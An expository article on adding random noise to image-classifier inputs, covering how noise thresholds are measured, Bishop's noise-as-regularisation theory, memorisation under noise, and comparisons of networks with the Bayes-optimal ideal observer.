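# Additive noise as a stress test for neural-network classifiers

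## Adding noise to a classifier's input and measuring the effect

Additive noise consists of random numbers added to the values of an input, usually one independent number for each pixel of an image. Researchers add a little noise during training because it can make a neural network more accurate on new images. They also use a lot of noise to make the task hard and find the point at which the network fails.

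A neural-network classifier is a program that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Its answer is the class with the highest score. The network computes the scores in several layers, which multiply the incoming numbers by adjustable weights, add them up and pass the results on. In training, an algorithm runs a training set of labelled examples through the network many times and adjusts the weights so that the scores agree better with the labels. Accuracy is the share of new inputs, taken from a separate test set, that the network classifies correctly. With K equally common classes, random guessing is right one time in K on average, so the chance level for ten classes is 10%.

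A network overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training set that do not recur elsewhere, so it performs better on training data than on new data. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) report a mild case in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*. Their ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, reached more than 99% accuracy on its training images and about 93% on images held back from training. Comparing the two figures makes sense only if both sets of data come from the same distribution, an assumption stated in lecture slides from the University of Toronto. Adding noise to only one set breaks that assumption.

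Most of the experiments use a few public collections of images. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10, according to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each pixel has three colour values, so one image is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet holds more than 14 million labelled photographs, and experimenters usually work with a selection of 1,000 classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions (noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts) to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend it for testing only and discourage training on the same corruptions.

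### What the noise does to an image

A three-by-three-pixel image, with 0 for black and 1 for white, shows a bright vertical stroke. Adding Gaussian (normally distributed) noise with a standard deviation (sigma, or σ) of 0.2 might change the pixel values as follows.

| Image | Noise | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.90, 0.10 | +0.06, −0.21, +0.13 | 0.16, 0.69, 0.23 |
| 0.10, 0.90, 0.10 | −0.17, +0.09, +0.25 | −0.07, 0.99, 0.35 |
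| 0.10, 0.90, 0.10 | +0.31, −0.05, −0.12 | 0.41, 0.85, −0.02 |

The stroke is still visible, although the background is now uneven and two pixels have values below 0, the value for black. Some experimenters clip such values to 0, but then the change is no longer purely additive.

Uniform noise makes every value between −w and w equally likely. Its standard deviation is w divided by √3, so a w of about 0.35 matches the noise in the table. Salt-and-pepper noise sets each pixel to pure black or pure white with a stated probability and leaves the rest unchanged. Strictly speaking, this is replacement rather than addition, because the size of the change depends on the pixel (a white pixel can only stay white or turn black). At a probability of 0.2, about four pixels in five keep their exact values, whereas Gaussian noise changes all of them. Cameras produce similar kinds of noise. Hendrycks and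 Dietterich attribute Gaussian noise to low light and impulse noise, the colour version of salt-and-pepper, to bit errors. Their set also includes shot noise, which occurs because light arrives in discrete units.

Thresholds from different papers can be compared only after conversion, because the effect of a given sigma depends on the scale of the pixels and how the noise is added. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, multiply sigma by the standard deviation of each input feature, so features that vary little in the data receive little noise. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, fade the image as they raise the noise. Their noisy input is (1 − p) times the image plus p times the noise, so at p = 0.9 the image has a tenth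 of its original strength.

Noise on inputs also differs from noise on labels. A grainy 7 labeled "7" is a noisy input, and a clean 7 labeled "1" is a noisy label. In these experiments, the labels still match the original digits. But extreme noise may leave so little of the digit that no method could recover it, and a wrong answer is then not evidence against the network.

### How far noise moves an image

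An image of n values is a point in a space of n dimensions, and noise shifts that point. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the shift is the sum of the squares of n random numbers. Each square averages σ², so the sum averages nσ², and the typical length is σ√n. For the nine pixels above, the formula gives 0.6, and the noise in the table has a length of 0.53.

The length of the noise is proportionally closer to its typical value when there are more pixels, because large and small squares balance out. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculate this for σ = 0.1. The typical length is about 0.17 in three dimensions and about 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, where n = 3,072. For the CIFAR-10 image, almost every draw of the noise has a length within 0.2 of that value. An all-white CIFAR-10 image is about 55 from an all-black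 one, so the noise typically moves an image about a tenth of the longest distance that pixel values allow.

The noise vector is long because it combines thousands of small, independent changes, but along any one direction fixed in advance it typically shifts the input by only σ, here 0.1. A classifier that relies on averages over many pixels can therefore withstand noise that looks severe. The average of 100 pixels, for example, has only a tenth of the noise of a single pixel.

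### Noise in training, in testing or in both

What an experiment can show depends on where the experimenter adds the noise. The oldest practice is to add it only during training and to test on clean images. Each image gets new noise every time it is used, so the network is never trained on exactly the same pixel values twice and has less opportunity to memorise them. The noise then acts as a regulariser, which is anything added to training that discourages overfitting. A theorem by Christopher Bishop relates small noise to a more familiar regulariser. *Harnessing the Power of Noise*, a 2024 survey by Abdolazimi, Jin and colleagues, also covers noise added to hidden layers, weights, outputs and the gradients used in training.

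A stress test adds noise only during testing. The experimenter trains a network on clean images, freezes it, and then raises the noise step by step. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that a network with about 93% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell to about 25% when salt-and-pepper noise affected a fifth of the pixels. Accuracy may have dropped because the noise destroyed the information needed to classify the images, or simply because the network had not been trained on such noise.

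Putting the same noise in the training and test images helps to separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of lost information, because it shows whether the task can still be learned once the noise is familiar. In the same study, accuracy on the noisy test images rose to about 91% once 10 to 20% of the training images carried the noise. The noisy images must therefore have kept enough information for 91% accuracy, and unfamiliarity caused nearly all of the earlier collapse. The benefit came from matching the training data to the test data. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues describe the noise as a regulariser, but their results do not support that in the classic sense, since accuracy on clean test images fell slightly, to between 91 and 92%, as the share of noisy training images grew.

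In the remaining case, the noise differs between training and testing. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images with salt-and-pepper noise and tested it on images with uniform noise. It performed at about chance level, 6.25% for their 16 classes, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. A change in the strength of the noise can also matter. Tahmassebpur and colleagues independently varied the amount of noise in training and testing on MNIST, replacing some pixels with random values. For each level of test noise, the best level of training noise was close to it. Clean training images were best only for clean test images.

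### From an accuracy curve to a single number

Experimenters usually plot the results of a stress test as a curve of accuracy against sigma. The curve starts flat, then falls steeply and levels out at chance. If noise is added only during testing, every point on the curve comes from the same network. Experimenters who also add noise during training commonly train a new network at each noise level, so their curve shows how well a network design can learn to classify at each level.

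The simplest summary is a noise threshold, the sigma at which accuracy drops to a stated value such as 50%. That value is arbitrary, and its meaning depends on the number of classes, since random guessing gives 50% accuracy with two classes but only 10% with ten.

Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, deal with this by measuring from the chance level. They fit the curve with a logistic function,

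accuracy(σ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + e^((σ − μ)/s)),

where a_max is the highest accuracy, a_min the lowest (normally chance) and s sets how gradual the fall is. The midpoint noise level μ is the sigma at which accuracy stands halfway between the two. For a ten-class network with 93% accuracy on clean images, halfway is 51.5%. The fit uses every point on the curve and also yields an error estimate, which a threshold read off the nearest data point lacks.

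Borras and colleagues also add noise to the numbers that pass between layers, because they have in mind analogue computer chips, whose calculations are imprecise. They add it either to all layers at once or to one layer at a time, to find the layers most sensitive to noise. LeNet-5, a small image network, had a midpoint noise level of 0.20 on CIFAR-10 when noise was added at all layers only after training, and 1.95 when it was also added during training. This version of LeNet-5 used batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers to a standard spread. For a plain fully connected network without batch normalisation, training with noise made much less difference, raising the midpoint from 1.63 to 2.89.

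Part of the tenfold gain arises because training can enlarge the weights, which makes the signal larger relative to noise of a fixed size inside the network. In tests with noise at single layers of LeNet-5, average weights grew 13 to 51 times larger than in copies with weights confined to the range from −1 to 1. Larger weights do not help in this way against pixel noise, which enters before the first weight, because they amplify the image and the noise alike. The midpoint of 1.95 for noise at all layers therefore does not show how much noise the same network could tolerate in its input.

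Summarising the curve with any single number also assumes that accuracy falls once, smoothly. Borras and colleagues show an exception in LeNet-5 without batch normalisation, with multiplicative noise (random factors instead of random additions) at one layer. Accuracy dropped to a plateau and then dropped again, so fitting the curve required two logistic functions.

Levene and Harris plot error instead of accuracy. They take the 95th percentile of the error over random draws of the noise and divide it by the error on clean inputs. For classifiers, they measure error with the Brier score, which is 0 when the network gives full probability to the right class and 1 when its prediction is maximally wrong. On MNIST, the error doubled at a sigma of about 0.15 and grew fastest at about 0.40. The clean score was 0.0137, so the doubled error was still only about 0.027. Dividing by such a small clean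 error makes a very accurate network look fragile at low noise levels.

ImageNet-C results need a different summary because the severities of fog and noise can't be measured on a common sigma scale. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. On clean images, the newer ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet. Under Gaussian noise it made 80% as many, so its advantage over AlexNet shrank by more than half.

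These measures don't show which wrong answers a network gives. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested three networks on images with uniform noise and found that their answers became concentrated in a few categories as the noise increased. Two networks can have the same noise threshold even if one spreads its errors across all the classes and the other gives almost every image the same label.

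## Small noise against overfitting and where the theory stops

Researchers were adding noise to training inputs by around 1990, when training sets were often small and networks overfitted easily. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, credits a 1991 study by Sietsma and Dow with showing experimentally that this can improve accuracy on new data. Koistinen and Holmstrom (1991), in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, measured the improvement on a task where the lowest possible error was known to be 11.6%. They drew points, each a list of four numbers, from two overlapping normal distributions, and a network with 44 adjustable weights had to tell which distribution a point came from. They trained the network either on the original points or on ten times as many noisy copies.

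| Original training points | Error without noise | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 28.1% | 18.9% |
| 88 | 26.4% | 16.3% |
| 176 | 21.0% | 14.5% |

Each figure is an average over 25 repetitions. With 44 points, the noise removed more than half of the avoidable error (9.2 of 16.5 percentage points), but the noise was large. An automatic procedure chose sigma separately for each class, and with 44 points the average choice was 0.82 for the class with a standard deviation of 1 and 1.61 for the class with a standard deviation of 2. With 176 points, the averages fell to 0.67 and 1.35. Koistinen and Holmstrom did not test a network with another regulariser, so the table compares noise only with no regularisation.

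Reed and Marks (1999), in the textbook *Neural Smithing*, explain that fresh noise blurs the data and so keeps a network from memorising its training set. To illustrate this, they trained a network with 671 weights on only 31 points in a plane. Without noise, the network drew a contorted boundary between the two classes. With fresh noise at σ = 0.1, the boundary was much smoother, even after very long training. Fixed noise worked less well. When they made 5 or 10 noisy copies of each point and reused them throughout training, the boundary remained complex, and with 30 copies a few kinks were left. Reed and Marks judged these boundaries by eye and gave no test error.

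### From noise to a penalty on slopes

Bishop showed that training with small noise has nearly the same effect as penalising steep slopes in the network's output. The simplest version of the derivation uses a network with one output, y(x), and a target t that is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. Ordinary training minimises E, the average of (y(x) − t)² over the data. If a noise vector ξ is added to each input, training minimises the average of (y(x + ξ) − t)² instead.

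For small noise, a Taylor expansion approximates the output near x from its slopes and curvatures at x:

y(x + ξ) ≈ y + Σᵢ ξᵢyᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼyᵢⱼ.

Here yᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to the i-th input value, and yᵢⱼ is a second derivative, which measures curvature. Subtracting t, squaring, and dropping every product of more than two noise values gives

(y − t)² + 2(y − t) Σᵢ ξᵢyᵢ + (Σᵢ ξᵢyᵢ)² + (y − t) Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼyᵢⱼ.

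The next step is to average over the noise. Each ξᵢ has mean zero, so the term with a single noise value disappears. The noise values are independent, so the product ξᵢξⱼ averages zero when i and j differ and σ² when they are the same. This leaves

noisy error ≈ E + σ² × average of [Σᵢ yᵢ² + (y − t) Σᵢ yᵢᵢ].

The sum of squared slopes appears because noise changes the output most where the output is steep. The other term depends on curvature. Where the output curves upwards, its average over the surrounding points is higher than its value at the centre. Noise then increases the error if the output is already too high and reduces it if the output is too low. (Bishop's paper prints the curvature term with an extra factor of ½, which is missing from his companion report *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995). The difference does not matter, because the term drops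 out.)

The curvature term can be negative and has no lower limit, so an algorithm that minimised this formula directly could keep reducing it by bending the output ever more sharply. The true noisy error is an average of squares and can never be negative, so the problem comes from dropping the expansion's higher-order terms.

Bishop removes the curvature term by looking at the minimum. The function with the lowest squared error gives, at each x, the average target there. If 70% of the examples at some x have target 1 and the rest have target 0, the best output is 0.7. The differences y − t are then −0.3 for 70% of the examples and +0.7 for the other 30%, which average to zero. Small noise moves the best output only by an amount proportional to σ², so at the new minimum the average of y − t is also proportional to σ². The curvature term already has a factor of σ² in front, which makes its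 contribution proportional to σ⁴. At the accuracy of the expansion it vanishes, and the result is

noisy error ≈ E + σ² × average of Σᵢ yᵢ².

A penalty on squared derivatives is called a Tikhonov regulariser. Noise with σ = 0.1 acts like such a penalty with a weight of σ² = 0.01. The proof assumes small noise, a large data set and a network flexible enough to come close to the best function.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. For an output between 0 and 1, cross-entropy is −ln y if the target is 1 and −ln(1 − y) if it is 0, so a confident wrong answer costs a lot. The same steps lead to the penalty

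½σ² × average of Σᵢ yᵢ² / (y(1 − y)),

with one such term for each output. Networks of this kind normally compute a raw score first and squash it into the range from 0 to 1 with a logistic function. Rewritten for the raw score, the penalty is ½σ² times y(1 − y) times the squared slope of the score. The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when y = 0.99, so the penalty on the score's slope almost disappears for examples that the network classifies with confidence.

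If Bishop's approximation is good, a network trained on clean images with the slope penalty should do about as well as one trained with noise. In *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011), Rifai, Glorot and colleagues tried both methods on MNIST and USPS, a smaller collection of handwritten digits.

| Training method | Test error on MNIST | Test error on USPS |
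|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 1.82% | 5.74% |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 1.66% | 5.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 1.33% | 4.85% |
| Slope penalty | 1.31% | 4.85% |
| Noise and slope penalty together | 1.19% | 4.6% |

Noise at σ = 0.1 gave the best results. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the noise and the slope penalty differed by two mistakes, which is well within chance variation. The network made 182 mistakes without a regulariser and about 50 fewer with either method.

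Rifai and colleagues still doubted that the curvature term cancels in practice. If a network's outputs are too high or too low on average, the term may encourage sharp bends, and Bishop's argument covers only the minimum, not the course of training. The near tie in the table suggests that these problems did little harm on these digits. But networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input and are now common, seemed to gain less from noise than from the slope penalty.

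### Linear models, where the result is exact

For a linear model with squared error, training with noise is equivalent to adding a penalty at any noise level, because a linear function has no curvature and the expansion is exact. *Neural Network FAQ, part 3 of 7* (Sarle, 1997) shows that training on enough noisy copies of the data gives the same weights as ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared weights.

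Suppose a single input x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is x itself. The true weight is then 1. A model that computes wx from inputs with added noise of variance 0.25 has an average squared error of

(w − 1)² + 0.25w².

The first term is the error from using the wrong weight, and the second is the error from noise that passes through the model. The sum is lowest at w = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. With this weight the error on noisy inputs is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the true weight, but the error on clean inputs rises from 0 to 0.04.

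The example has unlimited data and no unpredictable variation in the targets, so there is nothing to overfit, and shrinkage only makes predictions on clean inputs worse. With a small, messy training set, however, the weights fitted without added noise are inaccurate. Sarle notes that, under the usual statistical assumptions, some positive amount of noise always improves the expected result on new data, but no calculation from the training data can find an amount that is guaranteed to help.

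With several inputs, noise shrinks some weights much more than others. In a direction where the data vary independently of the other directions, with variance v, the weight is multiplied by v/(v + σ²). If the noise variance is again 0.25, a direction with variance 25 keeps 99% of its weight and a direction with variance 0.01 keeps 4%. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so broad patterns of light and dark vary much more than fine detail. Noise therefore makes a linear model rely more on the broad patterns.

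### Larger noise and the smoothed target

For nonlinear networks, the expansion leaves out terms that grow with σ⁴ and depend on curvature and higher derivatives, and these can matter a great deal. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, and a training example with target 1 lies at x = 0.1. The slope penalty is zero because the output is flat there, but noise with σ = 0.1 moves the example across the jump 16% of the time, which makes the average squared error 0.16. For Bishop's result, noise counts as small only if the output is close to a gentle curve over the distances the noise covers.

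Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data*, describe the effect of noise without a Taylor expansion. During training, the network receives a noisy input together with the label of the original. Several originals with different labels could have produced the same noisy input, but the network can give only one output for it. Under squared error, the best output is the average of those labels. If the training data cover the whole input space evenly, this average is the original target smoothed by the noise distribution, an operation called convolution:

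smoothed target at x = ∫ t(x − ξ) p(ξ) dξ,

where p is the probability density of the noise. Gaussian noise turns a sharp step between two classes into an S-shaped curve. With σ = 0.1, the target for a point 0.1 inside class 1 falls from 1 to 0.84. The boundary stays where it was, because the curve still crosses 0.5 at the step. Narrow features can vanish altogether, though. If a strip of class 1 runs through class 0 and is narrower than about 1.35σ, the smoothed target stays below 0.5 even in the middle of the strip. Smoothing helps if the strip reflects a few accidental training examples, but it does harm if the strip is real.

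The even coverage is essential, as the linear example shows. Smoothing a straight line with symmetric noise leaves the line unchanged, but the weight shrank to 0.8 because the inputs were concentrated around 0. A noisy value of 2 came more often from an original below 2 than from one above it. The average original was 1.6, which is what a weight of 0.8 gives. Reed and Marks state the general rule that, under squared error, the effective target is the expected label given the noisy input. This reduces to the smoothed target only when the inputs are evenly spread and the noise is small compared with their range.

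Reed and colleagues calculated exactly how noise affects the output of a network with a linear output and one hidden layer, whose units respond along an S-shaped Gaussian curve. Averaging the network's output over Gaussian noise has the same effect as dividing each hidden unit's weights and threshold by √(1 + σ²L²), where L is the length of the unit's weight vector. At σ = 0.1, a vector of length 1 hardly changes, one of length 50 shrinks to 9.8, and none can end up longer than 10, so the noise limits how sharply a unit can respond. Reed and colleagues checked the formula on a network with three hidden units. The calculation took a few seconds, while averaging over 2,000 noisy samples at each point of a grid took about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time. The root-mean-square difference between the two results was only 0.0145.

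### Memorising images through the noise

Real training sets are finite, and their images do not cover the input space evenly. Reed and Marks show that for such a set, the effective target at any point is a weighted average of the training labels. Each label's weight is proportional to the probability density of noise moving its example to that point. Koistinen and Holmstrom derived the same formula and recognised it as kernel regression, a statistical method from the 1960s. In their experiment with 44 training points, kernel regression had an error of 20.1%, close to the noise-trained network's 18.9%.

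This formula holds for noise of any size. Very heavy noise makes the weights of all the examples nearly equal, which leads to the centroid classifiers that Tahmassebpur and colleagues describe. When the noise is small compared with the distances between examples, the nearest example has almost all the weight, so the target near each training example is that example's label.

Images are far apart compared with the noise. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by only 0.1 in every value are about 5.5 apart. The noise would have to move a copy of one image 2.8 toward the other before the copy was equally likely to have come from either. At σ = 0.15, that is about 18 times the typical movement along any fixed direction. Noisy copies of different training images are therefore hardly ever confusable, and a sufficiently flexible network can still learn each image's label separately.

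Ford and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the training set and drew new noise for each image on every pass. They also randomly flipped, shifted and cropped the images and used weight decay. The table gives accuracy on training and test images with the same level of noise.

| Sigma | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
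|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00625 | 100% | 96.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% | 5.2 |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% | 9.6 |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% | 22.4 |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% | 37.2 |

At σ = 0.15, the network classified nearly all the noisy training images correctly but got more than a fifth of the noisy test images wrong. Fresh noise had stopped it from memorising exact pixel values, but it could still memorise the underlying pictures. The textbook explanation by Reed and Marks is therefore incomplete for large networks. The high training accuracy also doesn't show that the noise left enough information to classify new images, because recognising one of 50,000 familiar pictures is a different task from classifying a new one.

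On ImageNet, the gap shrank instead. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network at several noise levels. As the noise rose from σ = 0 to σ = 0.8, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 84.6% on clean training images and from 75.9% to 72.4% on clean test images, so the gap narrowed from 15.6 to 12.2 percentage points. A smaller gap is a benefit only if test accuracy rises, and here even the weakest noise, σ = 0.1, lowered it slightly, to 75.5%. ImageNet has many more training images than CIFAR-10, which may make them harder to memorise, but the networks also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

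### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent theory revisits Bishop's penalty under different assumptions. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) derives the penalty more directly by assuming that the network fits every training example, so y − t is zero at each of them and the curvature term vanishes. This assumption suits large modern networks, which often fit all their training data. The paper also assumes that realistic inputs lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Gaussian noise moves inputs in every direction, so most of it would push them off such a surface. If images varied along only 30 of 3,072 directions, about 1% of the noise's squared length would lie along those directions. The paper therefore proposes noise that follows the surface.

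*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) examines the training process, which Bishop's argument about the minimum does not cover. Gaussian noise adds its variance to the data's variance in every direction, as in the linear example. In the paper's experiment, noise with variance 0.25 also changed which components dominated the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. A weak component became prominent, and another faded. Noise can therefore affect what a network learns during training as well as the solution it reaches.

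Impulse noise breaks the assumption that the noise averages to zero, because it can only darken a white pixel and only lighten a black one. The first-order term, which cancelled in Bishop's derivation, therefore remains. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) shows that the resulting penalty on slopes is strongest for black and white pixels and zero for mid-grey ones, whose average change is zero. The paper argues that this encourages a network to use large-scale features. However, its derivation also relies on a second-order Taylor expansion, which is less reliable here than for weak Gaussian noise because impulse noise can turn a black pixel white.

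Whether noise improves accuracy on clean images seems to depend on the network. *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 experiment with multiplicative noise, which changes each value x to x(1 + κZ), where Z is a standard normal random number. For a plain network with one hidden layer, a strength κ of about 0.2 improved accuracy on clean test images, even though training already included random cropping and flipping. Stronger noise steadily reduced accuracy, to 49.88% at κ = 1.8. The paper reports no such gain for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and had other regularisers. The digit networks of Rifai and colleagues, which benefited from noise, were also plain, and the ImageNet network of Ford and colleagues, which did not benefit, was convolutional. A likely explanation is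 that shared filters and other regularisers already prevent much of the overfitting that small noise would otherwise reduce.

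## Networks measured against the best possible classifier in noise

Heavy noise can remove the information needed to tell the classes apart, so an accuracy of 76% may be poor or may be the highest any method could reach. An experimenter can find out which by comparing the network with the best possible classifier, the rule with the lowest possible error given how the data and the noise arise. Statisticians call this rule's error the Bayes error, and vision scientists call the rule an ideal observer.

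### Two known patterns

The lowest error is easiest to calculate when there are only two possible images. Suppose an experimenter picks pattern a or pattern b with equal probability and adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. The classifier receives the noisy image x and has full knowledge of both patterns and of sigma. If the original was a, the noise must have been x − a, which has a probability density proportional to

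exp(−|x − a|² / (2σ²)),

where |x − a| is the distance between x and a. The density for b has the same form. The pattern closer to x is therefore the more probable original, and no rule can do better than to choose it. (The centroid classifiers that Tahmassebpur and colleagues describe work in a similar way, with class averages in place of the patterns.)

This rule fails when the noise carries the image more than halfway to the wrong pattern. If the patterns are a distance D apart, the noise must move the image by more than D/2 along the line that joins them. Along any fixed direction, the movement has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so

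lowest error = Φ(−D / (2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below z.

Suppose the patterns have 784 pixels, like an MNIST digit, and b is brighter than a by 0.1 in every pixel. Then D = √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8. At σ = 1, the lowest possible error rate is Φ(−1.4), or about 8%, even though the noise in each pixel is ten times the difference between the patterns. At σ = 2, it is Φ(−0.7), or about 24%. A network with 76% accuracy would therefore be close to the best possible at σ = 2, but at σ = 1 it would make about three times as many errors as the best possible classifier.

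The low error is possible because evidence adds up over pixels. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities gives

evidence for b = Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ)(xᵢ − mᵢ) / σ²,

where mᵢ is the midpoint between aᵢ and bᵢ. The best rule answers b when this sum is positive. Each pixel counts in proportion to the difference between the patterns there, and pixels where they agree count for nothing. In the example, all pixels have equal weight, so it is enough to add up the deviations from the midpoint. Their total averages +39.2 for b and −39.2 for a. At σ = 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only 28, because positive and negative values partly cancel.

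| Pixels, each differing by 0.1 | Distance D | Lowest error at σ = 1 | Lowest error at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 48.0% | 49.0% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 30.9% | 40.1% |
| 784 | 2.8 | 8.1% | 24.2% |
| 3,136 | 5.6 | 0.3% | 8.1% |

Four times as many pixels, with the same difference at each pixel, double the distance D, so the same error occurs at twice the sigma. A noise threshold therefore depends on the size of the images as well as on the classifier. At a given sigma, the error depends only on D, so one pixel that differs by 2.8 has the same effect as 784 pixels that each differ by 0.1.

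*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general formula that covers noise correlated between pixels. With more than two patterns there is no such formula, and the error has to be computed by numerical integration or simulation. A class may also contain many images. Tjan, Braje and colleagues (1995), in *Human Efficiency for Recognizing 3-D Objects in Luminance Noise*, used a wedge, a cone, a cylinder and a pyramid, each drawn by computer from eight viewpoints. The best rule adds up the densities for all eight views of each object and picks the object with the largest total. This calculation is possible because the experimenter has a complete list of the images.

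### Efficiency

Accuracy is an awkward way to compare a real observer with the ideal one, because the effect of the same defect on accuracy depends on the noise level. Suppose an observer follows the best rule in the 784-pixel example but ignores half the pixels. At σ = 1, its error is 16%, compared with 8% for the ideal observer. At σ = 0.25 both errors are below 0.01%, and at σ = 10 both are around 45%, so the defect shows up clearly only at intermediate noise.

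Efficiency avoids this problem by comparing the strength of the signal that each observer needs. Pelli and Farell (1999), in *Why use noise?*, measure strength as energy, which is the squared contrast of a pattern added up over its area. They find the energy at which a person reaches a chosen accuracy, such as 64% correct, and calculate

efficiency = E_ideal / (E − E₀),

where E_ideal is the energy the ideal observer needs in the same noise, E is the energy the person needs, and E₀ is what the person needs without added noise. The subtraction allows for noise from other sources, chiefly the randomness of light and of nerve signals. In the 784-pixel example, energy corresponds to D². An observer who ignores half the pixels needs twice the energy for the same accuracy, so its efficiency is 50% at every noise level.

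Pelli and Farell report efficiencies close to 10% for people identifying letters. An ideal observer could therefore identify them equally well with about a tenth of the energy, or a third of the contrast. For detecting fine stripes without added noise, they cite an overall efficiency of 0.2%. Most of that loss comes from the observer's internal noise, whose effect is subtracted from the figure for letters.

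### A convolutional network and the ideal observer

Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, made the same kind of comparison for ResNet-18. They simulated camera images of a plain grey background, with or without a faint, known pattern, and the network had to decide whether the pattern was present. The only noise came from the random arrival of photons. With about 300 photons per pixel, its standard deviation was about 17 photons, or 6% of the brightness. A faint pattern hardly changes the standard deviation, so the noise was close to additive Gaussian noise.

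They trained a new network from scratch for each pattern and contrast, usually on 300,000 noisy pictures, and tested it on 5,000 more. They found the contrast needed for a fixed level of performance, equivalent to about 77% accuracy for an unbiased observer. Sensitivity is one divided by that contrast. They also tested a linear support vector machine, which classifies by a single weighted sum of the pixels. The table gives each sensitivity as a share of the ideal observer's. Energy grows with the square of contrast, so squaring the network's share gives its approximate efficiency.

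| Pattern | ResNet-18 sensitivity | ResNet-18 efficiency | Linear classifier sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular stripes | 97% | 94% | 37% |
| Faces | 94% | 89% | about 33% |
| Repeating textures | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| Irregular textures | about 33% | about 11% | about 33% |
| Stripes with all pixels shuffled | about 30% | about 9% | about 38% |

For stripes and faces, the noise accounts for nearly all of the network's errors. But when the pixels of the stripes were shuffled to new, fixed positions, the network's sensitivity fell by more than two thirds. The ideal observer's sensitivity did not change, because shuffling preserves the distance between the pattern and the plain background. Since the noise destroyed no more information than before, the network and its training must be responsible for the drop.

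Reith and Wandell attribute the loss to the network's design. The first layer of ResNet-18 applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels across the whole image. These filters suit patterns that repeat or vary smoothly, but an irregular texture needs a separate weight for every pixel. The first layer has only about 2% as many weights as Reith and Wandell count for the ideal observer. The whole network has about 11 million, far more than the ideal observer, so the loss is not simply due to too few weights. The linear classifier has the right form, because the best rule for one known pattern is a weighted sum of the pixels, but training did not find the best weights.

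Uncertainty about the signal makes the task harder even for the ideal observer. When a small patch of stripes could appear in any of 16 locations, the ideal observer was about half as sensitive as when the location was fixed. ResNet-18 still matched it, but the linear classifier's sensitivity fell to about a quarter of its earlier value. Without the ideal observer for comparison, an experimenter might have blamed ResNet-18 for its lower sensitivity.

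Near-ideal performance also depended on the amount of training and on the network. For stripes, ResNet-18 reached the ideal level only after 100,000 to 300,000 training pictures. Two older convolutional networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, came close to the ideal observer's sensitivity to stripes at higher contrasts but had only about half its sensitivity to faces. Reith and Wandell adjusted only the learning rate for these two, so further tuning might have helped. All of these networks had to detect one exact pattern, a much narrower task than recognising any photograph of a cat.

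### Generated images with known class probabilities

Image generators allow a similar comparison on more realistic images. A normalising flow is a reversible function, fitted to real images, that turns random numbers into a new image. Because the function is reversible, an experimenter can calculate the probability density of any image under each class. Bayes's rule converts these densities into class probabilities, which give the lowest possible error for the generated images.

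Theisen and colleagues fitted flows to MNIST and to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They varied the difficulty by changing the spread of the random numbers fed into the flow, which changes how much the classes overlap. Networks trained on 60,000 generated images came close to the lowest possible error on the easier sets, but the gap widened on the harder ones. Although this spread is not pixel noise, the result suggests that a network's avoidable errors can increase along with the unavoidable ones.

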